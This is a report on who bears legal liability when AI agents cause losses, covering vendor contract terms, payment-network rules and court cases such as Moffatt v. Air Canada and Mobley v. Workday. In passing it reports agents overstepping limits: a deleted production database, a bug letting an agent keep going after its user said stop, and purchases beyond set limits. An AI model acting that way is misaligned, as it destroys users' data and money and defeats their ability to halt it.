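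Anthropic excludes liability for all damages, direct or indirect, and then limits any remaining liability to the greater of six months' fees and $100. Someone who pays $20 a month could recover at most $120. Cursor uses the same formula for individuals. According to Loyal Agents, a project that proposes duties for companies towards the people their agents serve, Google's limit is the greater of $200 and twelve months' fees, under terms dated 22 May 2024. For Grok, under terms dated 10 April 2026, the limit is the greater of $100 and the fees paid.

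Anthropic's consumers also agree to cover the company's losses from claims arising from their use of the service or the service's actions, whether or not they broke a rule. If an agent made false hotel bookings and the hotel sued Anthropic, the contract would make the user pay Anthropic's losses. Consumer law in many countries restricts such clauses, and Anthropic acknowledges that some of its limits may not apply everywhere.

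Loyal Agents compared the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok as they stood on 19 April 2026. The survey is partly about agency in the legal sense. In law, an agent is someone who acts for another person and owes that person duties such as loyalty and care, as a seller's estate agent does. The survey sorted the terms into four categories:

| What the company does in its terms | Consumer products |
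|---|---|
| Expressly denies that it is the user's agent or owes duties of loyalty | 0 |
| Leaves the risk with the user without expressly accepting duties of loyalty ("implicit risk allocation") | 4 |
| Neither denies such duties nor clearly shifts the risk | 0 |
| Accepts defined duties, such as loyalty, care or confirmation before acting | 0 |

Paying for a subscription made no material difference. OpenAI and xAI, which makes Grok, deny any agency relationship in their business contracts but don't mention one in their consumer terms, which gives users a little more room to argue that one exists. That argument would be difficult because the consumer terms don't promise loyalty.

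Four products are too few to represent the whole market, and none is a specialist agent. Loyal Agents itself notes that a vendor can accept duties towards its customers even if the developer of the underlying model accepts none. The survey also predates OpenAI's November terms, which make users responsible for transactions made "on your behalf". That phrase usually describes what a representative does, but OpenAI accepts none of a representative's duties.

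### Why a copyright indemnity does not help

All three business contracts make one generous promise, which covers copyright claims over the AI's output. If an outsider brings such a claim against a customer, the company will generally defend it and pay the damages, and the liability cap does not apply.

The indemnity covers claims that outsiders bring against the deployer. It does not cover the deployer's own losses, such as when an agent deletes the deployer's database or sends $50,000 of its money to the wrong supplier.

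Third parties sometimes sue over harm caused by an agent. Clifford Chance gives examples of such harm: an agent might reject job applicants unfairly, mislead customers or misuse personal data. An indemnity for intellectual property does not cover these claims because they are about discrimination, misinformation or privacy. The firm concludes that the customer generally has no clear way to recover what such claims cost.

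Even a copyright claim can fall outside the indemnity when an agent is involved. OpenAI does not cover output used in combination with products it did not supply, and Anthropic excludes claims to the extent they arise from such a combination. Most agents combine a model with other companies' software in order to act.

Customers can make wider promises in return. Under the May 2025 agreement, customers must cover OpenAI against outsiders' claims related to any application they build on its services, including an agent. If a vendor's agent harmed a stranger who then sued OpenAI, the vendor would have promised to pay the damages and legal costs, without any cap.

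Anthropic asks less of its customers. They cover claims related to their inputs or to prohibited uses, except to the extent that a claim arises from Anthropic's own breach or violation of law. But nearly everything an agent does begins with an input, so a lawyer could interpret "related to" very broadly.

### A $400,000 loss

Suppose a deployer pays $24,000 a year for an agent that handles its purchasing. The agent deletes the supplier records and pays the wrong companies. The deployer loses $400,000: $150,000 in revenue while it cannot trade, $90,000 to rebuild the records, and $160,000 in payments it cannot get back.

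Terms like Cursor's exclude lost revenue, so the deployer cannot recover the $150,000. The exclusion for lost data probably rules out the $90,000 as well. The contract caps liability for the remaining $160,000 at twelve months' fees, so the deployer can recover at most $24,000, or 6% of its loss, and bears the other $376,000 itself.

The deployer may not recover even the $24,000. It must first show that the vendor broke the contract or was otherwise legally at fault, which is difficult when the vendor promised little and the deployer accepted the risks of automatic execution. It must then pursue the claim through arbitration if it bought on Anthropic's or OpenAI's terms, or in one of two Texas counties if it bought on Cursor's. Anthropic and Cursor also bar customers from joining class actions. Many companies would decide that $24,000 was not worth the lawyers' fees.

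If the feature that failed was a beta, an early version released for testing, the maximum liability may be zero. OpenAI and Cursor accept no liability for beta services, and new agent features often start as betas.

Gross negligence, which is carelessness far worse than an ordinary mistake, can increase what the deployer could claim. Under OpenAI's May 2025 terms, it removes both the cap and the exclusion of indirect losses, so the deployer could claim the whole $400,000. Under Cursor's terms, it removes only the cap, so lost revenue and data stay excluded and the deployer could claim $160,000. Anthropic's terms make no exception for gross negligence, so the limit stays at $24,000 unless the law overrides the contract.

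The same formula applies between the agent vendor and the model developer. Suppose the vendor has 1,000 such customers and spends $9,600 of the $24,000 each one pays on the developer's model. A flaw in the model then causes every customer the same $400,000 loss. Together they lose $400 million, and the vendor owes them at most $24 million. The vendor paid the developer $9.6 million over the year, so it can recover no more than that from the developer.

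| Party | Loss it bears if every claim succeeds up to the cap | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Deployers | $376 million | 94% |
| Agent vendor | $14.4 million | 3.6% |
| Model developer | $9.6 million | 2.4% |

The company whose model caused the loss bears the smallest part of it. If only one customer suffered the loss, the second cap would hardly matter, because the vendor would owe $24,000, far less than it pays the developer each year. But to recover that from the developer, the vendor would have to find a promise that the developer had broken, which would be hard under Anthropic's "as is" terms.

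A deployer might try to escape the vendor's cap by suing the model developer directly. Cursor's contract makes this harder for some models than for others. Its disclaimer of warranties protects outside model suppliers such as Anthropic, but its liability cap does not mention them. Both provisions protect Cursor's sister companies, including SpaceXAI, and one cap covers the whole group. A customer whose agent ran on Grok could therefore be limited to $24,000 from the vendor and the model developer combined. If the agent ran on Claude, the customer could also pursue Anthropic outside that limit, but would need a legal claim that did not depend on a contract.

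### What large buyers ask for instead

Clifford Chance thinks customers who pay large sums can probably negotiate better terms, while buyers of off-the-shelf tools may have no choice. It recommends asking for higher liability caps and better protection against the losses agents are most likely to cause.

These two requests work best together. Suppose the deployer in the example had negotiated a separate limit of ten times its fees, or $240,000, for lost data and mistaken payments. If the vendor also dropped the exclusion for lost data, the deployer could recover $240,000, which is 60% of its total loss. If the exclusion stayed, the deployer could recover only the $160,000 in mistaken payments, however high the limit.

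Buyers can also ask for a performance warranty. In Barry's article, Mark Khater, who heads the Centre for Strategy and Performance at the University of Cambridge, suggests a warranty of accuracy tailored to the particular use. For high-stakes uses, he would add a partial indemnity for losses from materially inaccurate output. Accuracy is hard to define when an agent takes forty steps to finish a task. It is easier to test a promise about a control, such as a promise that the software will never send a payment above $5,000 without a person's approval.

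Khater also asks for contracts to require vendors to disclose known problems, both at signing and as new ones emerge. Disclosure costs a vendor much less than paying for losses. The duty could cover problems like the Cursor bug that let an agent continue after its user had told it to stop. Customers notified of that bug could have tightened their agents' permissions the same week.

Without logs, a deployer may be unable to prove that anyone breached a contract. Clifford Chance warns that older technology contracts often give customers no right to see records of an agent's decisions, to suspend the agent in real time, or to get the supplier's help with an investigation. After the PocketOS deletion, the public saw the agent's apology but no full log. A contract could require the vendor to keep full logs for a year and hand them over after an incident.

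A vendor that agrees to all this needs matching terms from its own suppliers, or it could owe its customers more than it can recover. Suppose it accepts a $240,000 liability limit for each of its 1,000 customers but can recover no more from the model developer than the $9.6 million it paid that year. If a flaw in the model harmed every customer, the vendor could owe $240 million and have to cover $230.4 million itself. Few vendors could survive that, and the deployer's better contract would be worth very little.

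Negotiated contracts seldom become public, so it is hard to know how often buyers get better terms. One exception is the version of OpenAI's Services Agreement that the General Services Administration, which arranges purchasing for US federal agencies, approved on 30 April 2026. It removes the customer's duty to indemnify OpenAI, lifts the cap on liability for fraud and for injury or death caused by negligence, and replaces arbitration with the government's own dispute procedure. But the twelve-month cap still applies to a deleted database or a mistaken payment, and OpenAI's indemnity still covers only intellectual property.

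The federal contract is weak evidence of what bargaining can achieve. US law generally prevents agencies from promising open-ended indemnities, so OpenAI had to drop that clause to win the business. Individual agencies may also have negotiated better terms in their order forms, which take priority over the main agreement. Still, one of the largest buyers in the world approved standard terms that would leave it bearing nearly all of a loss like the one in the example. Barry writes, without giving figures, that large banks have enough purchasing power to demand all of Khater's terms but that most do not use it.

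### Why vendors refuse

Price is the plainest reason. The vendor in the example receives $24,000 a year and cannot take on a $400,000 risk without charging for it. If one customer in a hundred suffered such a loss each year, covering those losses in full would cost the vendor an average of $4,000 per customer, about a sixth of the fee. If one in ten did, it would cost $40,000 per customer, and the vendor would do better to leave the market. Without good figures on how often agents fail, neither side can tell which rate is closer to the truth.

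Vendors also cannot see how customers use their products. A model developer does not know whether an agent has access to a test copy or the only copy of a company's records, and it did not choose the agent's permissions. This is a good reason to refuse to pay for losses that follow from a deployer's own choices, such as keeping no backups, but not to refuse a warranty on the vendor's own controls. Cursor, for example, does not need to know anything about a customer's database to test whether its approval step stops a command.

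Clifford Chance adds that the vendor largely controls whether an agent behaves within its permissions. Once a customer has set those permissions properly, it can do little more about the model's behaviour, so it matters less that the vendor doesn't know the customer's systems.

Another defence is that AI output is probabilistic, so the same request can produce different results and some will be wrong. Barry finds this fairly persuasive for a consumer chatbot, but much less so for an expensive business product sold for consequential decisions. A vendor would be unwise to promise that every action will be correct, but it can still promise a measured error rate on an agreed set of tasks and pay if the actual rate is worse.

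The most serious objection is that one flaw could produce thousands of claims at once. Ordinary business accidents are mostly independent, so a company can pay for a few each year out of all its customers' fees. But a faulty model update could reach every customer on the same day. In the earlier example, 1,000 customers paid the vendor $24 million and lost $400 million. Full liability would probably bankrupt the vendor before most of them received anything, whereas the cap limits what it owes them to a year of their fees.

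Yet developers already accept a risk of this kind for copyright. If a court found that training a model had infringed copyright, many customers could face claims at once, and the developer's indemnity has no cap. Developers may find that risk easier to accept because they chose the training data and can estimate what is in it. But they also chose how to train and test the model, which weakens their case for refusing all liability for its behaviour. A vendor could offer each customer a higher cap and separately limit the total it would pay all customers for any single flaw. Customers would then recover most of an isolated loss but share a fixed sum if the same flaw harmed many of them.

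## What tool providers, banks and shops put in their terms

An agent can do damage through a tool provider that supplied neither the agent nor the model, as PocketOS's agent did through Railway. Several tool providers now include clauses about agents in their terms. PromptArmor's *Vendors are Deflecting Liability for Anything 'AI'* collects clauses from seven companies. PromptArmor sells alerts about changes to such terms, so it has a reason to make them sound alarming, but the terms themselves are strict.

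### Vercel, Docker, JPMorgan Chase and Target

Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, has added a clause on agents to its *Terms of Service*. ConductAtlas' *AI Functionality User Responsibility and Legal Binding* dates the clause to 2 June 2026. Users must configure "appropriate settings, permissions, confirmation processes and other safeguards" and agree to be "legally bound" by what agents do for them. For Vercel's own AI features, users are bound only by actions "in accordance with your settings", so a user could argue that an action that violated a setting was not binding. The clause has no such limit for outside agents that the user has given access. In both cases, Vercel denies responsibility for any resulting loss.

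Docker makes software for packaging and running programs, and sells sandboxes that restrict which files and networks an agent can reach. In terms dated 26 August 2026, Docker (2026) holds customers responsible for the actions of its AI features "as if Customer had performed them directly", even if the customer never approved an action and nobody could have foreseen it. Docker accepts no liability for any autonomous action. If an outsider sues Docker over something an agent did for a customer, the customer must pay, even if the agent was inside a Docker sandbox.

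JPMorgan Chase's *Terms of use* make anyone who uses an agent on the bank's systems responsible if the agent misreads an instruction, "performs unintended actions or exceeds the authority you gave it". The bank defines an agent broadly enough to include a simple scheduled script. But it states that its terms do not reduce its legal duties to clients, so a client whose agent pays the wrong person keeps whatever protection the law gives. The terms carry a revision date of August 2016, though the clause on agents must be much newer.

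The American retailer Target lets customers connect an approved agent to their accounts. The 22 March version of its *Terms & Conditions* (2026) contains two slightly different rules. Under the first, an agent's actions count as the customer's if they fall within the permissions the customer approved. Under the second, all purchases by an authorised agent are "considered transactions authorized by you". TechSpot concluded that customers must pay even if the agent orders the wrong items. That is a fair reading of the second rule, but Target also promises to judge disputes by the permissions in force, the evidence of authorisation and the applicable law. A customer who had let an agent fill a basket but not place orders would have a good case for disputing a purchase it made.

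### Authorised, disclaimed or barred

Companies use three techniques in these clauses, each with a different effect. Suppose an agent orders six televisions from Target when its owner wanted one.

Target can hold the owner to the purchase of all six televisions by deeming the order authorised. A disclaimer would stop the owner from claiming losses from Target, but would not settle whether the owner had bought the televisions.

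A condition of access determines whether the agent may use the service at all. If Target had never approved this agent, the owner would have broken Target's rules by using it, and Target could cancel the order or close the account.

| Company | Deems the action the customer's | Disclaims the result | Sets conditions of access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vercel | Yes, but for its own AI only within the user's settings | All loss from agents' actions | User must have the right to use any credentials supplied |
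| Docker | Yes, whether or not the customer authorised it | All liability for autonomous actions | Customer must follow the AI suppliers' usage policies |
| JPMorgan Chase | Makes the user responsible, even beyond the agent's authority | General disclaimer for the website, with legal duties to clients preserved | Agents must identify themselves and label their traffic |
| Target | Yes, for agents the customer has authorised | The conduct of outside agents | Customer and Target must both approve the agent |

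Conditions of access can also expose an agent's vendor to legal claims, even if the vendor never agreed to the provider's terms. In March 2026 Amazon won a preliminary injunction against Perplexity's shopping agent, even though users had let the agent into their own accounts. *Building Responsible AI Agents*, by Melcher, Culp and Harned, warns that if an agent cannot bind its user to a platform's terms, the platform may hold the agent's developer directly liable for unauthorised access. The paper suggests that the agent pause to show the user the terms, or at least keep a record of what it accepted.

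Some conditions are hard to meet. JPMorgan Chase requires agents to "clearly and deterministically label all agentic traffic", which the software around a model can do every time. It also requires agents to answer truthfully whenever anyone asks whether they are human, but PromptArmor objects that no language model can guarantee this. Even a careful customer could break the labelling rule, because few agents identify themselves reliably and customers can seldom add a label themselves.

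### One bad flight

TinyFish's *The Chargeback Form Has No Box for This* retells an example from lawyers at the firm Goodwin, in which an agent books a flight on the right route, under budget and from an approved seller. The flight has a one-hour connection in which the traveller must clear customs and recheck bags, so the ticket is useless. Suppose the ticket cost $480, the traveller's limit was $500, and the seller does not give refunds.

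The shopper gave the agent vendor's software an instruction, a price limit and a way to pay. The software chose the flight and sent the order to the merchant, a travel site. The merchant's bank sent the payment request through the card network to the shopper's bank, which approved it. The card was valid and the price was within the limit, so neither bank had any reason to stop the payment.

If the shopper complains, the money may return by the same route. The shopper's bank can credit the shopper and start a chargeback, which reverses a card payment. The merchant's bank then takes the money from the merchant, who can contest the claim with evidence. Chargeflow's *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* (2026), a guide from a company that handles chargebacks for merchants, describes who bears the loss by default:

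| The shopper's complaint | How the agent paid | Who bears the loss by default |
|---|---|---|
| "I did not authorise this" | Authenticated token from a card network's agent scheme | Usually the shopper's bank |
| "I did not authorise this" | Card details entered at checkout | The merchant |
| "The agent bought the wrong thing" | Either | The merchant, unless it shows that the order matched the instruction and the listing |

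The agent vendor does not appear in the last column. According to Chargeflow, no card network rule makes it liable for a chargeback. Under OpenAI's terms for ChatGPT Wallet, a payment service it launched in November 2026, OpenAI does not decide or fund refunds or chargebacks unless the law requires it. The shopper therefore cannot use a chargeback to recover money from the company whose software chose the flight. They could bring a claim under that company's own terms, but consumer terms usually leave little to recover.

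The merchant in the flight example would have a strong defence because it sold the ticket exactly as listed, and the ticket met every limit the shopper had set. The shopper would then bear the $480. TinyFish's *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed* reports that neither Visa nor Mastercard has a dispute code for agent purchases, so the shopper would have to file the complaint under a code meant for another kind of dispute.

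A merchant that loses a dispute loses the sale and pays a fee. The dispute also counts towards the ratio card networks use to identify problem merchants, even if an agent caused it. Chargeflow gives Visa's usual American threshold as 1.5% of sales, for merchants with at least 1,500 fraud and dispute records a month.

### When American law protects the shopper

Two federal rules protect shoppers from payments they did not authorise. Regulation Z covers credit cards, and Regulation E covers debit cards and other electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts. If a thief uses stolen credit card details, the cardholder owes at most $50, whether or not the thief used an agent.

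The position changes once the shopper has given the agent permission. Under Regulation Z, a payment is unauthorised only if whoever made it had no "actual, implied or apparent authority". Regulation E does not treat a transfer as unauthorised if the consumer gave the person who made it access to the account. The Consumer Bankers Association (CBA) therefore argues that the limit on consumers' liability "may not apply when agents are involved". The CBA has an interest in this reading because its members would otherwise bear many of these losses, but the wording of the rules partly supports it. Chargeflow treats the question as open because regulators have not applied either definition to AI agents.

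Apparent authority could cost shoppers the most. The slide deck *Delegating to Machines* explains that an agent has actual authority when the user explicitly authorised the action, and apparent authority when the merchant reasonably believed it had permission because the order came through the user's authenticated account. If the agent had paid $700 for the flight despite the $500 limit, it would have had no actual authority, but the merchant would have seen only a normal order from a genuine account. The shopper could then lose Regulation Z's protection for a purchase they had expressly ruled out.

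The shopper could answer that an AI agent is not a legal person, so it cannot be the "person" to whom a consumer gave access. A bank would reply that the shopper gave access to the agent's vendor, which is a legal person. The shopper would do better to show that the merchant received the $500 limit with the order, because the merchant could then hardly have believed that a $700 purchase was within that limit.

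Customers may also need to withdraw permission in more than one place. Regulation E's exclusion ends when the consumer tells the bank that the person no longer has permission to make transfers. Disconnecting an agent in Target's settings does not notify the bank.

None of this affects complaints about the seller's own failures. If the merchant never issues the ticket, the shopper has the same complaint whether a person or an agent placed the order. The CFPB, the American consumer finance regulator, advises people in *How can I get a refund on a product or service* to ask the seller first and then contact the card company about disputing the charge. These protections depend on the payment method. Chargeflow warns that payments in stablecoins, digital tokens designed to hold a steady value, have no chargebacks by default.

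### What the payment schemes record

Card networks and technology companies are building schemes to record what a shopper permitted. *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026) dates Visa's framework to 18 April 2026. Under the October edition of the rules, as Chargeflow describes it, an agent provider must obtain the cardholder's consent and check their identity before storing a card. The agent may buy only within criteria the cardholder has set, and its instructions must have an expiry date. An order confirmation must remain available for at least 120 days.

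Visa also uses the deeming technique. Its rules, as quoted by TinyFish, make the cardholder responsible for the agent's actions "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction". This fits poorly with the requirement that the agent stay within the cardholder's criteria. If an agent provider ignores the $500 limit, it has broken Visa's rules and Visa can expel it, but the cardholder is still responsible for the purchase. Visa does not specify how a bank should weigh this rule in a dispute.

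Other payment schemes keep similar records. Mastercard's Agent Pay gives registered agents tokens that stand in for the card number, and it records what the buyer meant to buy. Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses one record for the purchase details and the user's consent, and another to approve a specific amount.

These records would help a shopper prove that an agent had spent $700 despite a $500 limit, but they would help much less with the bad connection. Visa describes each payment in its European programme as "directly linked to a verified user and their explicit instruction", which would also be true of the useless ticket. TinyFish's *Who Pays to Unwind It* notes that the records Visa requires preserve the instructions and the order, but not how the agent interpreted the instructions or why it chose one option over another. Luitel (2026) argues in *Google can track exactly how your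 agent spends your money* that Google's protocol has the same weakness and is "no help" with a purchase the user did not approve.

A record of consent does not by itself change who pays. Worldpay's *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* states that "No liability shift exists yet" for agent purchases. Worldpay, a payment processor that lobbies on merchants' behalf, explains that the existing rules for authenticated tokens generally leave fraud losses with the cardholder's bank. A scheme that authenticates the agent properly can therefore protect a merchant, but only against claims of fraud.

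Older authentication methods don't work well for agents. FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer* explains that card networks divide payments into those a cardholder makes while present and those a merchant makes later with permission given earlier. An agent's purchase fits neither category cleanly. According to Chargeflow's summary, the law firm also notes that agents lack the device data and biometrics used in 3-D Secure, a common online check of the cardholder's identity. If the check isn't completed, the merchant keeps the fraud risk.

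American Express went further than the other networks in April 2026, when it announced that it would cover charges resulting from a registered agent's error. PYMNTS's *American Express to Back Purchases Made by Customers’ AI Agents* describes this as a future benefit for eligible customers who have authorised the agent. The benefit could cover the $480 ticket, depending on how the company defines an error. The announcement does not specify whether American Express or the merchant would ultimately pay.

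ChatGPT Wallet relies on confirmation instead. The shopper approves each purchase with a biometric check, which covers only the merchant, items, amount and delivery details on the screen. If an important detail changes, the shopper must approve the purchase again. This would stop the $700 purchase if the shopper was paying attention. It would also make it much harder for shoppers to win a later claim that the purchase was unauthorised, even if they approved the flight without noticing the connection.

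### What a tool provider can see and what it can stop

Tool providers argue that they cannot tell a good instruction from a bad one. Vercel's *Updates to Legal Terms* (2026) holds customers responsible even when an outside agent runs up a large bill without their knowledge. Vercel explains, "We're unable to determine which actions were or weren't within your knowledge". If providers had to refund every bill that a customer called a surprise, some customers would use agents freely and deny knowing about the expensive results.

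This is a good argument against making the provider pay for an instruction it carried out correctly. The travel site had no way to know that the shopper would hate the connection, and the payment company could not have recognised the mistaken lamp refund. But a provider can offer a spending limit, a key that expires or a delay before permanent deletion without knowing what a customer intended. Often only the provider can add these to its service, as PocketOS found with Railway's tokens.

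Whether Vercel can fairly require customers to configure their own safeguards therefore depends on the settings it offers. It gives customers activity logs and lets them control access when they connect a tool. The logs should help show whether an agent stayed within its permissions, which does not depend on what the customer knew. But Vercel's list of questions includes who decides whether an action was within scope, and the company answers only that customers must review their settings.

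Confirmation steps slow down the automation that customers bought an agent for, and they stop being useful if there are too many. A provider could require confirmation only for actions that are expensive or hard to reverse, and use credentials with limited permissions for the rest.

The providers' argument is weakest when their own barrier fails. Suppose a customer confines an agent to one folder in a Docker sandbox, and a flaw in the sandbox lets it delete the payroll records. The customer chose the right setting, and only Docker could have fixed the flaw. Yet Docker's terms make the customer responsible for the deletion and list "failure of security mechanisms" among the losses Docker excludes. Splunk, which sells log-analysis software, appears to accept more liability. On PromptArmor's reading, Splunk remains liable for defects in its AI features and for its own gross negligence, while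 customers are responsible for misuse, bad configuration and missing human oversight.

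## Court rulings on whether the deployer, the user or the vendor acted

An outsider who sues Docker never accepted its terms, and even between companies that signed a contract, the contract may not cover the point in dispute. A court then has to decide whose statement, decision or action the software's output was. Courts have dealt with versions of that question in four cases. The software only produced text in two of them and screened job applicants in another. The most recent case is the only one in which an AI agent acted on another company's website.

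### Air Canada's chatbot

After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It answered that he could buy a regular ticket and apply for the reduced fare after travelling. The answer linked to a page on the airline's site that contradicted it, according to Deeth Williams Wall's *BC Tribunal Finds Air Canada Liable for Inaccurate Advice*. Air Canada refused him the partial refund. Business Law Today, a legal journal, reports that the airline admitted the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed out that the answer had included the link.

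Moffatt took his claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small disputes. Air Canada argued that the correct information was elsewhere on its website. It also argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but the tribunal observed that it had not explained why. The tribunal wrote that Air Canada was "in effect" treating the chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called this "a remarkable submission" (quoted in Low, 2024, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*). The "separate legal entity" phrase was the tribunal's summary of an argument that the airline had barely made, though commentators often attribute it to the airline.

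In February 2024 the tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving someone false information that they rely on. According to Lerners, a Canadian law firm, Moffatt had to prove that the airline owed him a duty of care, its chatbot's answer was wrong or misleading, the airline was careless, he relied on the answer, and he lost money as a result. *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* (Thompson, 2024) reports damages of C$650.88.

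Lawyers disagree about how much the decision matters. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, calls it a milestone but says it extends the law only slightly beyond older cases about pre-programmed machines. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, calls it "a low-level decision" that analyses the problem superficially. Both descriptions are fair. A small-claims decision does not bind other courts, but Air Canada's argument was weak enough that a higher court would probably have rejected it too.

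The tribunal based its decision on carelessness and did not hold that a company must pay for every mistake its chatbot makes. A deployer that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might therefore still have a defence. Because Moffatt claimed only against the airline, the tribunal did not have to consider whether the company that built the chatbot should pay part of the C$650.88.

### Google's AI Overviews

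Moffatt was a customer of the company whose chatbot misled him, but in January 2026 a Munich publishing house found that Google's AI had made false claims about it to strangers. The claims appeared in an AI Overview, a summary that Google's AI writes from search results, when someone searched for the publisher's name together with *Betrugsmasche*, the German word for a scam. Google's own autocomplete had suggested the word. The overview began with "Yes" and stated that the publisher was known for dubious business practices. It also linked the publisher to companies with which, according to a sworn statement, it had no connection. The source listed first did not mention the publisher.

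The publisher's lawyers complained on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to the address they had used and referred them to an online form. Three weeks later, Google asked for more information, and the publisher went to court.

Google argued that it had only displayed other people's information, as search engines do, so it had to act only after someone alerted it to an obvious violation. It also argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI output blindly. LG München I (2026), the regional court that heard the case, rejected these arguments on 28 May. The AI overview had its own wording and structure and made claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. Google had chosen to offer the AI, and only Google could influence its algorithms, so the court treated the overview as Google's own statement.

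The judges accepted that users could check the links but did not think this excused Google. They compared the overview to a false newspaper headline, for which a publisher is liable even though readers could find the truth by reading the article. They also pointed out that the overviews would be much less useful if people had to check every source anyway.

Their other reason applies well beyond search engines. The websites had never made the false claims, so suing them would not have stopped the claims. If Google had not been responsible either, a publisher in this position would often have had no remedy against anyone. A model can produce a harmful statement or action that no person wrote or chose, and the victim then needs some company to sue.

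Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, calls the falsehood "ordinary enough" but the court's theory of liability unusual. The ruling is still provisional. The court awarded no damages but granted an interim injunction that forbids Google to repeat the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each repetition. Such an injunction does not require proof of fault, which German law usually requires for damages. Google said it would appeal, according to the news report *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*.

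The judges also did not decide whether Google has to check an overview before anyone complains, because this publisher had complained. A duty that starts with a complaint works reasonably well for text, which a company can take down. It would not have helped PocketOS, whose agent deleted the database in nine seconds.

Google also trained the model, built the search engine and showed the summary to users, so the court did not have to separate those roles. If a hotel chain put another company's model on its website, the chain would not be the only company influencing the algorithms. The headline comparison would still count against the chain, but the argument about control would apply partly to the model developer.

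### Should an AI agent count as its deployer's agent?

In *AI and Liability* (June 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders generalize from the Canadian and German decisions. They argue that the law should treat AI agents as agents, in the traditional legal sense, of "the person or organization that deploys them". A company that hires people to write summaries is liable for their errors, and a company whose representative signs a contract is bound by it. If using AI removed that liability, companies would have a reason to replace careful employees with error-prone software.

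They accept that this could be expensive. They cite tests that found mistakes in about 10% of Google's overviews and calculate that, at five trillion searches a year, Google produces 16,000 faulty summaries a second. That figure is too high because it assumes that every search produces an overview, but if only one search in ten did, there would still be about 1,600 a second. They would accept losing some uses of AI because no company could afford to take responsibility for them.

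The rule suits a company that puts AI in front of the public, but it is less clear how it applies to a shopper who uses an agent to buy things. Schneier and Sanders ask whether Visa, which is working with OpenAI on shopping agents, will take responsibility when "its AI" buys something the customer does not want. But the shopper put the agent to work, so Schneier and Sanders's rule could make the shopper responsible, as Visa's rules already do.

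The comparison with human agents is also imperfect. An employer is not always liable when an employee acts far outside the job, but the victim can then sue the employee. An AI agent cannot pay damages or appear in court, as Frankfurt Kurnit points out. If courts copied the rules for human agents exactly, a victim could have nobody to sue when software exceeded its authority. Schneier and Sanders's rule would therefore have to make deployers liable for more than employers are now, and they don't discuss how much more.

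### Workday's screening software

In the cases above, the losing company had itself presented the AI's answers to the public. In February 2023, Derek Mobley instead sued a software vendor, Workday, for discrimination based on race, age and disability. He did not sue the employers that used Workday's software to screen applicants. Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, had applied for more than 100 jobs at such companies, and all of them rejected him. According to Chang's *Stanford Law Review* essay *Algorithm as Agent*, the rejections often came within minutes, frequently before anyone at the employer had opened his file.

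Workday replied that it only supplied software and that its customers made the hiring decisions, according to Appalach AI's *Workday AI Hiring Class Action*, a guide for employers. American anti-discrimination law mainly covers employers, so Mobley argued that Workday was covered as an "employment agency" or as an "agent" of the employers. In July 2024 the federal court in northern California dismissed the employment agency claim, because nothing showed that Workday recruited candidates, but allowed the agent claim. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that the court found it plausible that customers had delegated to Workday their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates.

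"Agent" has its older legal meaning here and refers to Workday the company, not its software. The court asked which company was doing work that employers normally do themselves, and did not treat the algorithm as anyone's employee.

According to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), the court was partly trying to avoid a loophole, and the EEOC supported the theory. Suppose a vendor knew its tool rejected older applicants and sold it to employers who were unaware of the bias. The applicants would struggle to prove that any employer meant to discriminate. If the vendor could defend itself by saying it merely supplied software, the only company that knew about the bias would escape a claim for intentional discrimination.

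The case has grown since then but is still far from a final judgment. In May 2025 the court let Mobley notify other applicants aged 40 or over so that they could join the age claim, according to Fisher Phillips' *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action*. In January 2026 Workday argued that the federal age law does not protect job applicants from policies that unintentionally harm older people, according to the trade publication HR Dive. In June 2026 the court ruled on another attempt by Workday to have claims dismissed. The law firm Freeman Mathis & Gary reports that the court let disability claims proceed on the theory that the software may use signs such as employment gaps, which can reflect illness. Duane Morris, another firm, stresses that this was not a final ruling on the merits.

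At this stage a court mostly considers whether the alleged facts, if proved, would support a claim. Nobody has yet proved that Workday's software discriminated, or even that it rejected Mobley without an employer's decision. The theory depends on delegation, so a vendor whose tool only sorts applications by date would have a much better defence than one whose tool turns people away. Suing the vendor does not release the employers, and other applicants could still sue them.

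The ruling weakens the claim, found in many AI agent vendors' contracts, that the customer makes all the decisions. A court may also look at what the product does. The more work an agent takes over from a customer's staff, the harder it is to describe its vendor as only a software supplier.

### Amazon, Perplexity and the meaning of "access"

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a web browser called Comet with an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop for its user. Amazon told Perplexity before the launch that it would not allow Perplexity's AI products in its store. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) reports that Perplexity declined to label the Assistant's traffic. Labels would have let Amazon identify and block it. Amazon sued in November 2025, after technical blocks and a formal warning letter failed.

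Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the principal federal law against hacking. It had to show that Perplexity had intentionally accessed a computer without permission, obtained information and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney found "strong evidence" of a violation and granted the injunction, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended the injunction during the appeal and set it aside on 4 August.

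The appeal depended on whether Perplexity had "accessed" Amazon's computers, which the court took to mean entering them. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes how the judges understood the system. The browser on the user's computer requests a page from Amazon and displays it. The Assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions about what to do next on the page but never contact Amazon's servers.

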